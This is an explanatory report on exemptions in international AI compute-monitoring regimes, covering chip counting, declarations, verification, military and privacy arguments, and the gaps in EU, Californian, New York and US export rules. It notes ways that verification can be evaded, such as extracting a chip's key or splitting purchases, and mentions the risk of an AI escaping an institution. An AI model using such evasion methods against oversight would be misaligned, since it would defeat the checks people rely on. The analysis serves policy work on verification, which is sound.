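# Exemptions in compute-monitoring regimes for AI

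## What is a compute-monitoring regime, and what does it mean to exempt something from it?

A compute-monitoring regime is a set of rules and checks that shows where AI chips are and what their owners do with them. "Compute" means the processing power needed to build and run AI systems. States or companies that join make some promise about their AI work, such as to build no system above a certain size, and the monitoring lets the others check that promise. An exemption releases a site, a workload or an actor from some or all of the monitoring, on stated terms. The obvious candidates are militaries and cloud companies, which rent out computing power and have promised their customers confidentiality.

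No compute-monitoring regime operates between states yet. The proposed designs differ considerably, but most start with the chips, and they proceed in roughly the same order.

### Why regulators look at chips

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by a group of independent scientists, turns to compute as a substitute for inspecting AI models directly. It judges today's methods for examining what a model can do too weak to prove much to another party. The most capable systems need compute, and the amount used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Compute at that scale fills large buildings, so inspectors can count it and find it more easily than data or an algorithm. A supplier can also refuse to sell a chip, whereas anyone can copy code. Few companies make these chips, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's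 most advanced AI chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises against relying on monitoring data centers alone. Secret data centers may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at distributed training, which spreads one job over many sites so that no single site stands out. Scher and Thiergart would start by counting chips as they pass through the narrow supply chain, before they reach any data center.

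Monitoring compute requires units to measure it. Training builds a model by adjusting the numbers inside it over a vast amount of data, and inference is running the finished model to get answers. People measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, also called a GPU-hour when the chip is a GPU (graphics processor). Because chips differ in power, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, which express each chip's power relative to one H100, a data-center chip from the American company NVIDIA. A chip with half the H100's power counts as 0.5.

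The whole approach depends on being able to convert these units into one another. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a real training run achieves 40% of that, one chip-hour yields about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. An illustrative run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then take about 7 million chip-hours, or 58 days on 5,000 chips. A legal limit written in FLOP can therefore be converted into a limit on chips and time, which an inspector can check.

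### The four steps

Monitoring begins with locating the chips. In the low-tech version, inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think states could start on this immediately if they let each other's inspectors in. In the high-tech version, a chip responds remotely to signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each response limits how far the chip can be from that server. This needs new chips or an added processor, and it fails if someone extracts the chip's private key, the secret number that proves its identity, because another machine can then respond in its place. Both versions also depend on a secure supply chain, because a chip that smugglers divert before the first count is never recorded.

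Next, owners declare what their chips are doing, such as how many are training a certain model, how many are running inference and how many are idle. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "declared" for whatever an owner self-reports, preferably through technology that keeps the details confidential. The UN board describes a variant for large training runs in which the developer notifies its government or an international body beforehand, and the cloud provider confirms the notice before providing the computing power.

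Then an inspectorate has to check the declarations. This is the hard part, because the owner may be lying and in any case does not want to hand over its model, data or code. The inspectorate could re-run a sample of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust and compare the results. It could attach devices that read the traffic between chips, or meters that record their power use. It could also restrict the wiring. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text, but not the constant exchange of updates that a training run across many such groups needs. Three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues set out rely on people rather than devices: whistleblower programs, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. States could have these three in place soonest,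 though how well they work depends on how many staff know about a violation and how loyal they are.

The last step, compute accounting, covers what remains. The data center keeps a register of its chips' activities, the inspectorate verifies as many entries as it can, and the owner then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the inspectorate can confirm 6.5 million of them, the remaining 0.7 million are too few for the forbidden run in the earlier example, which needs 7 million. But ten such sites together would have enough unverified chip-hours that month, and so would this one site over ten months. The argument therefore works only for a stated period, and only if the total includes every site that could cooperate. Scher and Thiergart call the argument "non-trivial" for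 most ways of classifying what chips do, which seems about right.

Exemptions matter because of this last step. If inspectors may not examine a workload, they cannot subtract its chip-hours, which stay in the unverified remainder with any that a cheat might be hiding. Even an honest exempt user can therefore make it harder to prove that everyone else is complying.

Compute accounting also covers only the chips that the inspectorate knows about. A regime could account for every known chip and still miss a hidden data center, and Baker and colleagues treat the search for such sites as a separate task. A hidden site is a violation, whereas the other parties have agreed not to look at an exempt site, or not to look at it closely.

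Inspectors can already count chips and interview staff, but most of the other monitoring methods have not been built. Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of the mechanisms they describe need years of research before use. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip-based and device-based layers until that research makes substantial progress. The UN board found that expert estimates for developing verification hardware robust enough for use between rival states ranged from "two years and tens of millions of dollars" to "impossible." This uncertainty matters for exemptions because a military would have much less reason to ask for one if an inspector could confirm that its workload breaks no rule without learning anything else about it.

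### Exemption and exclusion

An exclusion differs from an exemption, though people loosely use "exempt" for anything a rule does not cover. An exclusion limits the regime's scope, so nothing about the excluded activity has to be declared. Scher and Thiergart would exclude most of the world's processors by listing which ones count as AI chips, as US export controls already do. Baker and colleagues confine their scheme to uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, so a laboratory with fifty GPUs would not be inspected.

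An exemption releases something from monitoring that the regime would otherwise require. Someone requests the exemption, and it has a holder and terms. The parties can later review or withdraw the decision to grant it.

The difference between excluding chips and exempting them also affects how a regime's exempt share is calculated. This share is exempt compute divided by all declared compute, and excluded chips count toward neither figure. A government could therefore make its exempt share look smaller by arguing for a narrower definition of "AI chip", which would remove some of its computing from the calculation without changing what inspectors can see. Negotiators would benefit from considering the definition and the exempt share together.

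The distinction is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Scher and Thiergart consider excluding data centers that hold only a few AI chips, but they propose self-reports and physical inspections to verify that a site is small enough to qualify. Even an excluded site may therefore have to admit an inspector once.

### Four criteria for exempting

A rule can pick out what it exempts by size, site, workload or actor. The examples here are invented:

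- Size: a cluster of fewer than 500 AI chips reports its chip count once a year and nothing more.
- Site: inspectors stay out of one named naval data center.
- Workload: a hospital's inference on patient records stays unread, wherever it runs.
- Actor: a country's armed forces, or its universities, skip inspection on every chip they operate.

Size is the easiest of these to verify, because it only takes counting, but it can miss distributed training. Scher and Thiergart worry that several clusters of around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, and conclude that a regime aimed at well-resourced states may have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

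If an exemption covers a named site, inspectors can at least watch what goes in and out, because the site has walls and a known number of chips. An exemption for a type of workload comes closest to what people want to protect, but verifying it is circular, because an inspector has to know what the chips are running, which is what the exemption withholds. Inspectors would have to rely on indirect evidence instead, such as a slow outside link that permits inference but blocks large training runs.

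A treaty can exempt an actor, such as the armed forces, in one line, but the exemption is hard to apply because armies rent commercial cloud services and their contractors work for other clients. The drafters would have to decide whether a contractor's cluster counts as military on the days when it does military work. They can also combine criteria, and a careful exemption probably would. For example, it could cover only the armed forces' inference, at two named sites, on no more than 10,000 chips.

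### Three depths of exemption

The criteria determine who or what gets an exemption, but not which obligations the exemption removes. Suppose that the regime forbids training runs above some number of FLOP. The navy might be exempt from declaring the computing at its data center, from having inspectors examine the content of that work, or from the training limit itself.

| Exempt from | What the inspectorate can still learn | Does the limit on training apply? |
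|---|---|---|
| Declaration | That an exemption exists, and perhaps an outside estimate of the site's size | Yes |
| Inspection of content | The declared location, number of chips and general purpose | Yes |
| The substantive rule | Possibly everything, if declaration and inspection continue | No |

People most often misread the right-hand column. A site can be exempt from inspection and still have to obey the rule. If the navy trains a model above the limit at such a site, it has broken the agreement, and a whistleblower or a foreign intelligence service could still expose the violation. If the navy were exempt from the rule itself, the same training run would be lawful. Someone who hears that "military AI is exempt" should ask which kind of exemption the speaker means.

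An exemption from one part of a regime does not necessarily extend to the others. A regime could exempt a licensed laboratory only from the limit on training compute, say for safety research, and still inspect it more closely than anyone else.

The exempt share is calculated as a fraction of declared compute, so it leaves out any compute that is exempt from declaration and makes the regime look more complete than it is. The simplest fix is to require even the most secret holders to declare their total compute in H100-equivalents, with no further details. Some will object even to this. The UN board observes that basic facts such as location or computing capacity can reveal strategically sensitive information.

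### Where things stand in December 2026

No international compute-monitoring regime is in force. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who would work on site, question staff and examine hardware if governments set up such a regime. The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for this, have only held talks so far.

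The United States and China held a first AI dialogue in September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, as Roytburg (2026) reported on the 24th in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. They agreed to establish a standing dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua, China's state news agency, published the terms in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House released matching terms, though it prefers the phrase "super intelligence" to "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Neither published version of the AI item mentions chips, declarations or inspectors.

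Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called on both countries to prevent AI risks and to keep AI always under human control, according to Xinhua's Russian-language report, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). Trump's public position, as given in the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), was less promising for any monitoring scheme, because international inspection of data centers would be a fairly demanding form of global AI regulation.

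The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave CNBC a more specific account. He said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. The Reuters report of his remarks, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions no way to check this. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. If Bessent's account is right, the two governments have accepted a rule without monitoring for their armed forces, the part of the state least likely to admit inspectors.

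Meanwhile, Washington restricts who gets chips. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad. There are some signs of change in China. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a December 1 column, that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as secondary. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

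## Why exempt anything, and why do some people oppose it?

A government that joins a compute-monitoring regime lets foreigners inspect some of its most valuable machines. People who favor exemptions argue that inspections do harm because inspectors learn things they don't need to know. Opponents reply that a dangerous AI system is just as dangerous in a friendly data center. Both sides are partly right, and they disagree less once it is clear which requirements an exempt site doesn't have to meet.

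### Military and intelligence secrecy

Armed forces and spy agencies have the most obvious reason to keep inspectors out. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a transparency-security trade-off: a state has to reveal information to show that it is complying, but revealing it can make the state less secure. An inspector who visits a military base to check weapons may also learn where the base is vulnerable, or discover that the state has been bluffing about its strength.

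A military that regards its AI chips as a crucial part of its power will not want a rival to know where they all are. Even in peacetime, the locations would help someone plan a cyberattack. Such a military would therefore object to a register that only lists sites, as well as to inspections.

The trade-off is more severe when the information is more sensitive, when the check reveals more than whether the host is complying, and when the rival knows less already. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that they would expose his regime's security apparatus and so help foreign powers attack the regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, and one of the main reasons is that inspectors would have had to gather information about the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including trade secrets. But if a rival's intelligence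 agencies already know everything that an inspection might accidentally reveal, the inspection does the host no harm.

Harack and colleagues think states can find a workable balance for most of the agreements they examine. They judge that nobody could verify rules on data-center computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make verification possible. Rules on AI-enabled weapons are harder to verify because the weapons are mobile and serve sensitive purposes. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of those rules even after the five years.

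The trade-off blocks an agreement when a state cannot tolerate undetected cheating by its rival, and no check is both reliable enough for that state and discreet enough for the rival. The two may then go without a deal that both would have preferred. AI makes this more likely, because a military that depends more on AI has more to hide and can tolerate less secrecy from its rival. An exemption helps each state protect its secrets but makes cheating harder to detect.

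Harack and colleagues take a middle position. They doubt that every military would accept detailed records of what its chips do, but think less specific or aggregate data could still reassure a rival.

### Stolen models and customers' data

Companies worry that someone will steal their models' weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies the weights has the finished model without paying to train it. Baker and colleagues ask for confidential verification mainly because of this risk. Theft could also undermine the monitoring regime, since a stolen model could end up with someone inspectors aren't watching.

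Protecting confidential information is a good reason to restrict what inspectors can take away, but a weaker reason to keep them out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that shows how far such restrictions can go. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who want to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone who plans a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must first show the inspectorate all the code and data. Inspectors examine these on site or through a secure system that logs their access, and they may not take data or storage devices out of the facility. These limits are meant to protect health records, banking data, trade secrets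 and classified material.

A nervous company would still have plenty of reasons to object. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in person, wherever it takes place, and the inspectorate can ask for copies of the model, including the final one. A European developer would have to trust two foreign governments and an international body with its model, which is its main asset.

Customers' privacy is a slightly different matter, because the people at risk usually haven't signed any agreement. A cloud provider may have promised a hospital that nobody will read its patient records. But the patients lose very little if an inspector learns that the hospital rented 200 chips for a month. Their privacy is a reason to hide the content of the work, but not the amount. Harack and colleagues add that any method that protects secrets well enough to satisfy militaries could probably protect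 commercial and personal information too. Until such methods are in use, the privacy argument for leaving some content unread is fairly strong.

### The cost of watching small users

A size threshold avoids the need to inspect every gaming computer. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, which is strictly an exclusion rather than an exemption. In 2025 that many H100s cost about $500,000, so few private individuals would own more. Scher and colleagues consider data centers with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

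The paper also considers how much harm a cluster of this size could do, estimating that sixteen H100s, working efficiently, would reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach the banned 10²⁴. A small owner could therefore exceed the reporting threshold unnoticed, but reaching the prohibited one would be impractical.

Plan A, a proposed US-Chinese agreement from the scenario *AI 2040*, would also exempt laptops and phones unless production was heading for about twice its current level, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. At present growth rates, that would happen in the mid-2030s. Governments might then cap production or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI.

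Any size limit goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, work that needs 16 H100s now would need about five in a year and fewer than two in two years. Their draft therefore also restricts research that makes training more efficient, which is a major restriction to impose to keep a small exclusion safe. Without it, someone would have to keep lowering the limit.

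### Winning signatures

The other reason for exemptions is political. Some states may refuse to join without one, and a regime that lacked the United States or China would achieve little. Scher and colleagues accept that powerful states will sign only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks advocates underrate this problem. Plan A would cover about 99% of the world's AI compute. He argues that Chinese leaders could fully understand the risks of AI and still prefer weaker systems under their own control to a scheme that exposed sensitive research and constrained their military. Both sides would also have to trust each other not to use inspections to collect intelligence. He expects Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and other places that matter to the chip supply chain to bargain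 for their own exemptions.

He is probably right about the bargaining, but his argument, unlike the one from secrecy, has no natural limit, because it would justify any exemption a state makes a condition of signing. Each exemption also sets a precedent for the next state to cite. The value of a signature depends on what the treaty still covers after the exemption. A treaty that governed all civilian computing could be well worth having if the exempt militaries lacked the chips to build the dangerous system themselves, but close to worthless if they had them.

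### Does it matter who builds it?

Opponents of exemptions base their case on the danger of advanced AI. Scher and colleagues hold that anyone who built superintelligence, anywhere on Earth, would threaten everyone, because nobody knows how to keep such a system under control. If that is right, a system built by a military or a government would be no safer. The 2023 draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Andrea Miotti co-wrote, follows the same reasoning and would require every member to prohibit "civilian or military" development and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP.

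How much it matters who builds an AI system depends on which danger the rule is meant to prevent. If the danger is loss of human control, the builder's competence and patience matter, but its nationality and legal status do not. If the danger is criminal misuse, a regime could reasonably trust a known hospital more than an anonymous customer. If states mainly fear a surprise attack by a rival, that rival's military is about the worst candidate for an exemption.

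### The dispute over a single exempt project

Miotti also co-wrote a proposal that does contain an exemption, and a very large one. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes banning advanced AI development everywhere except in one international institution. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Only that institution, MAGIC, could train models above the compute threshold, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ FLOP.

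An online commenter on the compute-cap treaty noticed that its text did not mention this consortium, MAGIC, and argued that adding it would be a very bad idea. The commenter wrote that the case for a cap is that nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and that an AI could escape from an international organization as easily as from a company or an army. If the cap is so low that exceeding it is certainly safe, the commenter argued, countries will want to exceed it for their own critical projects, and if it is high enough to leave doubt, MAGIC cannot safely exceed it either. The commenter also thought that people could accept a cap with no exceptions, but would not accept being told that a more responsible group would handle the danger for them.

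The treaty is less clear-cut than the comment suggests. Under it, an international agency would research highly powerful AI systems and could lift the limit if it found compelling evidence that it could build them safely. The text leaves open whether the agency may cross the limit during that research.

Hausenloy and colleagues base part of their case on security. They want MAGIC to be among the most secure facilities on Earth, with computers cut off from the internet, biometric entry, background checks and teams that work separately. These measures would make theft and leaks less likely, but they only partly address the commenter's worry that the AI system itself could escape despite the security.

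Their better argument is that MAGIC, with no competitors, could move slowly. It could begin with models at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and work on making them easier to understand and control. If it could not prove a model safe, it would stop and wait, which a company in a race can hardly do. This weakens the commenter's dilemma, because the risk of crossing a threshold depends partly on how carefully a developer crosses it, and some levels might be reckless for a racing company but tolerable for a slow monopoly. But the argument depends on MAGIC stopping when it should, and they concede that they lack substantial evidence for the safer designs they have in mind.

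One advantage of a joint project over an exempt army is that rivals are members of it. Harack and colleagues think agreements to pool AI resources can be verified even today, because shared institutions normally give their members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the pooled resources. The accompanying ban on advanced AI outside the project is much harder to verify.

The advantage also disappears if a major rival is left out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a partnership between the United States and its allies could carry out the largest training runs, while states without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. Exempting such a partnership from a global limit would look to Beijing much like exempting the Pentagon.

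### Assuming the worst

Exemptions may also damage trust even when nobody is cheating. Scher and colleagues reject a voluntary system for submitting chips to monitoring because they expect the United States and China to each assume that the other is hiding chips. They are writing about undeclared chips, but an exempt site gives each side better grounds for the same suspicion, since both know that the site exists.

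Suppose that two countries each have an exempt military cluster large enough to train a forbidden system. Even if both are obeying the limit, neither can prove it. A cautious defense ministry will plan for the possibility that the other country has already started training, and the natural precaution is to start its own run in the exempt cluster, where no inspector will see it. The exemption thus creates both the motive and the opportunity for a violation that neither country originally wanted. Harack and colleagues argue more generally that such cooperation lasts only when each side can detect the other's cheating. Foreign intelligence may provide some of that knowledge, and the problem does not arise if the exempt clusters are clearly too small to train such a system.

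### Where the authors of proposals stand

Most of these proposals would apply the rules to militaries. Scher and colleagues would not exempt the armed forces from their training limits, but they would allow lighter inspections of sensitive facilities, which could include more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during visits. They recognize that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but still insist on verifying that these agencies' data centers are not being used for dangerous AI work. If the inspectorate cannot get enough assurance about some chips, the owner must switch them off, so a site too secret to verify could not operate. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that lighter treatment for some sites could damage the agreement if other members thought it unfair.

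*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats military computing as a primary target for monitoring and calls for infrastructure to verify the compute that participating countries use to develop military AI. It hypothesizes that growth in compute tracks particular risks more closely in military AI than in AI generally, and its case for limits depends on research confirming this.

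Others are more agnostic. Baker and colleagues include military limits among the rules their methods might verify. Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that future treaties may have to govern very sensitive uses, but they endorse none of the agreements they analyze.

Friedman would begin with narrow obligations and managed access to declared civilian clusters. Under managed access, the host may hide sensitive things from inspectors but must still show whether it is complying. Friedman does not argue that militaries deserve an exemption, but his first steps would leave their data centers uninspected, perhaps for a long time.

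A rule without military exemptions is also harder to enforce. A researcher who has drafted a verification system for use between rival states remarks that verification most needs to withstand determined cheating when military systems get no exemption and a secret violation could bring a strategic advantage. Inspectors would then face hosts with excellent hackers and a great deal to hide. Opponents of exemptions should take this difficulty seriously, since most of the necessary tools do not exist yet. However, exemptions lower the technical standard only because they leave the most difficult sites unchecked.

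### Exempt from inspection, or from the rule?

Some of these reasons would disappear if an inspector could confirm compliance and learn nothing else. They include military secrecy, fear of theft and promises of confidentiality to patients. Such concerns can justify at most an exemption from inspection, or in the military's case from declaring exact locations, but not permission to train a larger model than everyone else may train. Similarly, the cost of monitoring small users can justify leaving them unmonitored, but not exempting them from the limits on training. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, nobody may use unmonitored chips for prohibited training.

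An exemption from the rule needs a different argument, namely that the forbidden activity is worth its risk when this particular holder does it. MAGIC relies on that claim. Scher and colleagues allow for it on a smaller scale, with an inspectorate that could authorize exemptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. These could include training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which the inspectorate would oversee. The holder would be free of the limit but still subject to inspection, which is the reverse of what a military usually wants.

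Wanting more states to sign can be a reason for either kind of exemption, so negotiators have to find out which one a reluctant state needs. A navy that wants to hide its work may accept a sufficiently discreet check. If it rejects every such check, or says it needs models above the limit, it is asking for an exemption from the rule. It would have to argue that the military advantage is worth the danger, and its rival's navy could make the same argument.

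## What do existing rules on AI compute leave out?

Several laws use computing power or chips to decide whom they cover, and each leaves something out. The European Union, California and New York set thresholds for training runs, and the US Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips. None of these laws monitors chips continuously. Most require a company to file a report or get a license at a particular moment, after which officials depend largely on the company to tell them if anything changes. This makes the laws poor models for inspection, but they are better evidence of what governments leave out of binding rules and whether anyone who benefits from an omission has to notify officials.

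### Military and research work in the EU

The EU AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models, such as the models behind chatbots, since August 2025. Article 2 excludes any AI system marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes." The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it covers systems run by private contractors as well as those run by defense ministries.

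The word "exclusively" narrows this exemption a little. If a company sells one system to both an army and a hospital, the Act covers the system but not the army's own use of it. The Act also covers a military system that the police later borrow for ordinary law enforcement. But the developer and its client decide between themselves whether a system's purpose is exclusively military, and nobody has to tell the European Commission, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, about that decision or that the system exists. An official who disagreed would first have to learn about the system some other way.

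Article 2 also excludes models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It separately excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. This second exclusion ends when the product is released, but the one for scientific research has no end date or size limit. A public laboratory could therefore train an enormous model only to study it, without having to notify the Commission.

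For general-purpose models that do reach the market, the Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the illustrative run described earlier. The Commission can amend this threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power well in advance, so the notice can be due while the model is still training.

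Models that a company trains and keeps for itself are harder to classify. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, would exempt a company's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that no customer depends on. Under the recital's next sentence, however, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the Act. Lawyers could disagree about how to reconcile the two sentences, and this matters because a company's most capable model may be one it has not released.

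The Act contains one exemption in the strict sense. A provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument, and it publishes a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk. It therefore knows how many providers have requested this exemption and how many have received it, but it has no such figures for military systems.

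### Size limits in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. By the earlier conversion, that is about 70 million chip-hours, or 58 days on 50,000 H100s. A company that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sells it in both California and the EU must therefore notify the European Commission but has no duties under SB 53.

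The law also sorts developers by revenue, which is a reasonable measure of whether they can afford lawyers but a poor measure of how many chips they have. Developers with more than $500 million a year must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Smaller developers above the compute threshold only have to notify the state of serious safety incidents and publish a report when they release a model. A start-up with rich investors and few customers could therefore train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and use it only in-house without telling the state about the training run, the chips or the model, unless there was a serious safety incident.

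SB 53 has no general military exclusion like the EU's. However, it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, and its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government. A Pentagon contractor might benefit from both provisions without filing a claim for either. By contrast, if the state accepts a federal incident-reporting scheme as equivalent to its own, a developer that wants to use the federal scheme must first declare this to the Office of Emergency Services.

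New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds for compute and revenue. Large developers will also have to file an identifying statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The law exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they are doing academic research, so the exemption depends on both the actor and the workload, two of the criteria described earlier. A university does not need to apply for the exemption. If it carried out a large training run jointly with a company, someone would have to decide how much of the run counted as academic, and the law does not require the university to tell the state what was decided.

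These omissions are unsurprising in laws about transparency and safety plans. California's law is meant to show how large companies manage catastrophic risks, which doesn't require counting chips. But a compute-monitoring regime could not use these thresholds unchanged, because developers calculate their own training compute and the states have no independent count of chip-hours to compare it with.

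### The US reporting duty that Trump revoked

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, came closer to creating a register of compute during the about fifteen months it was in force. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from developers on their plans for training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

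The order set the cluster threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second, for machines in one data center with fast links between them. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so reaching the threshold took about 100,000 of them. Someone with two separate clusters of 60,000 H100s would not have had to report either, even though each could have completed a 10²⁶-operation training run in about seven weeks. The run itself would still have been reportable, so the duty to report runs covered large runs on clusters below the threshold. The duty to report clusters helped when a developer hid a run, because the developer might still have had to report the cluster.

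Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalized the rule. No federal requirement has replaced the register of large clusters inside the United States.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Export controls have the most detailed exemptions, because they set a general license requirement and then list who is exempt from it. They also exclude the very large number of chips that American companies buy and install in the United States, because those chips are not exports.

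The most ambitious attempt was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It was issued in the last days of the Biden administration by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. The rule would have required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes the rule's three tiers of countries. The first tier contained the United States and eighteen close allies, and the third contained China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes. All other countries were in the second tier, each with a national quota.

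BIS measured these quotas in total processing performance (TPP), a score that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Each country in the middle tier could receive 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 high-end GPUs, and could double that by giving the United States certain assurances.

Under a separate exception for small orders, a buyer outside the embargoed countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, roughly 1,700 high-end GPUs, without a license. The buyer had to certify to the exporter that it was within the limit, and the exporter had to send BIS a copy of the certificate within 30 days. The chips had to go directly to the buyer, not through a distributor, which would have made it harder for an intermediary to collect many small orders and pass them on.

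The exception was aimed at small purchases, but its limit applied to each year's purchases and not to the total a buyer held. After three years, one buyer could have had 5,100 GPUs without needing a license. If they were H100s, that would be enough for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about 57 days. A group that set up ten separate buyers could have bought more than that many GPUs in the first year, unless BIS noticed the connection between them.

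Data-center operators that wanted more could apply to become validated end users. These were companies that BIS had vetted and would let receive chips without a license for each shipment. The conditions were strict. According to the text that the Bureau of Industry and Security published, an approved operator had to do the following:

- submit a complete count of its chips at every facility each February and August, including chips it had lost, damaged or resold;
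- keep its records for five years and cooperate with audits of both records and facilities;
- get permission before training the most advanced models outside the allied countries, although it could rent out chips there for inference.

Operators from the allied countries in the first tier could receive unlimited chips, but the rules limited where they could install them. They could place no more than 25% of their total AI computing power outside the first tier, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American operators also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with a million identical chips could thus have placed at most 500,000 abroad, including at most 250,000 outside the first tier and at most 70,000 in a country such as Malaysia.

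To check these percentages, BIS needed to know each company's total computing power, including the chips it kept at home. An American company that wanted to operate abroad without individual licenses would therefore have had to reveal domestic holdings that export law otherwise ignores. A compute-monitoring regime could likewise require anyone who wants an exemption expressed as a share of their computing power to declare the total first.

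No one knows how well this would have worked, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Most companies had until May 15 of that year to comply. Parts of the older controls stayed in force. According to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026), BIS later confirmed that exporters still needed a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or parent in an embargoed country or Macau, because that requirement predated the rule.

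In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased export controls by allowing case-by-case license review for some chips bound for China, up to the class of NVIDIA's H200. It capped the volume of each such chip going to China at 50% of the volume going to American customers. Sellers also had to check who would use the chips.

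### The November 2026 rule

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could often rent one. The law firm Wiley Rein traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A customer in Shanghai could therefore use chips in Malaysia without the chips entering China. Because the rules excluded cloud access outright, nobody had to claim an exemption, and BIS got no list of who was renting what.

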